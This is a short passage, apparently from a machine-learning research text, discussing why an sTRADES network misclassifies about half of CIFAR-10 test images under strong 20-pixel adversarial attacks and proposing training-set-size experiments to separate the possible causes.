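These bounds therefore can't explain why the sTRADES network misclassifies about half of the CIFAR-10 test images under the strongest known 20-pixel attacks. The cause could be too few training images, a weak training attack or the network's design. Training the same network on 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 images would help separate these explanations. If robust accuracy on test images were still rising steeply at 50,000, more data would be the obvious thing to try.
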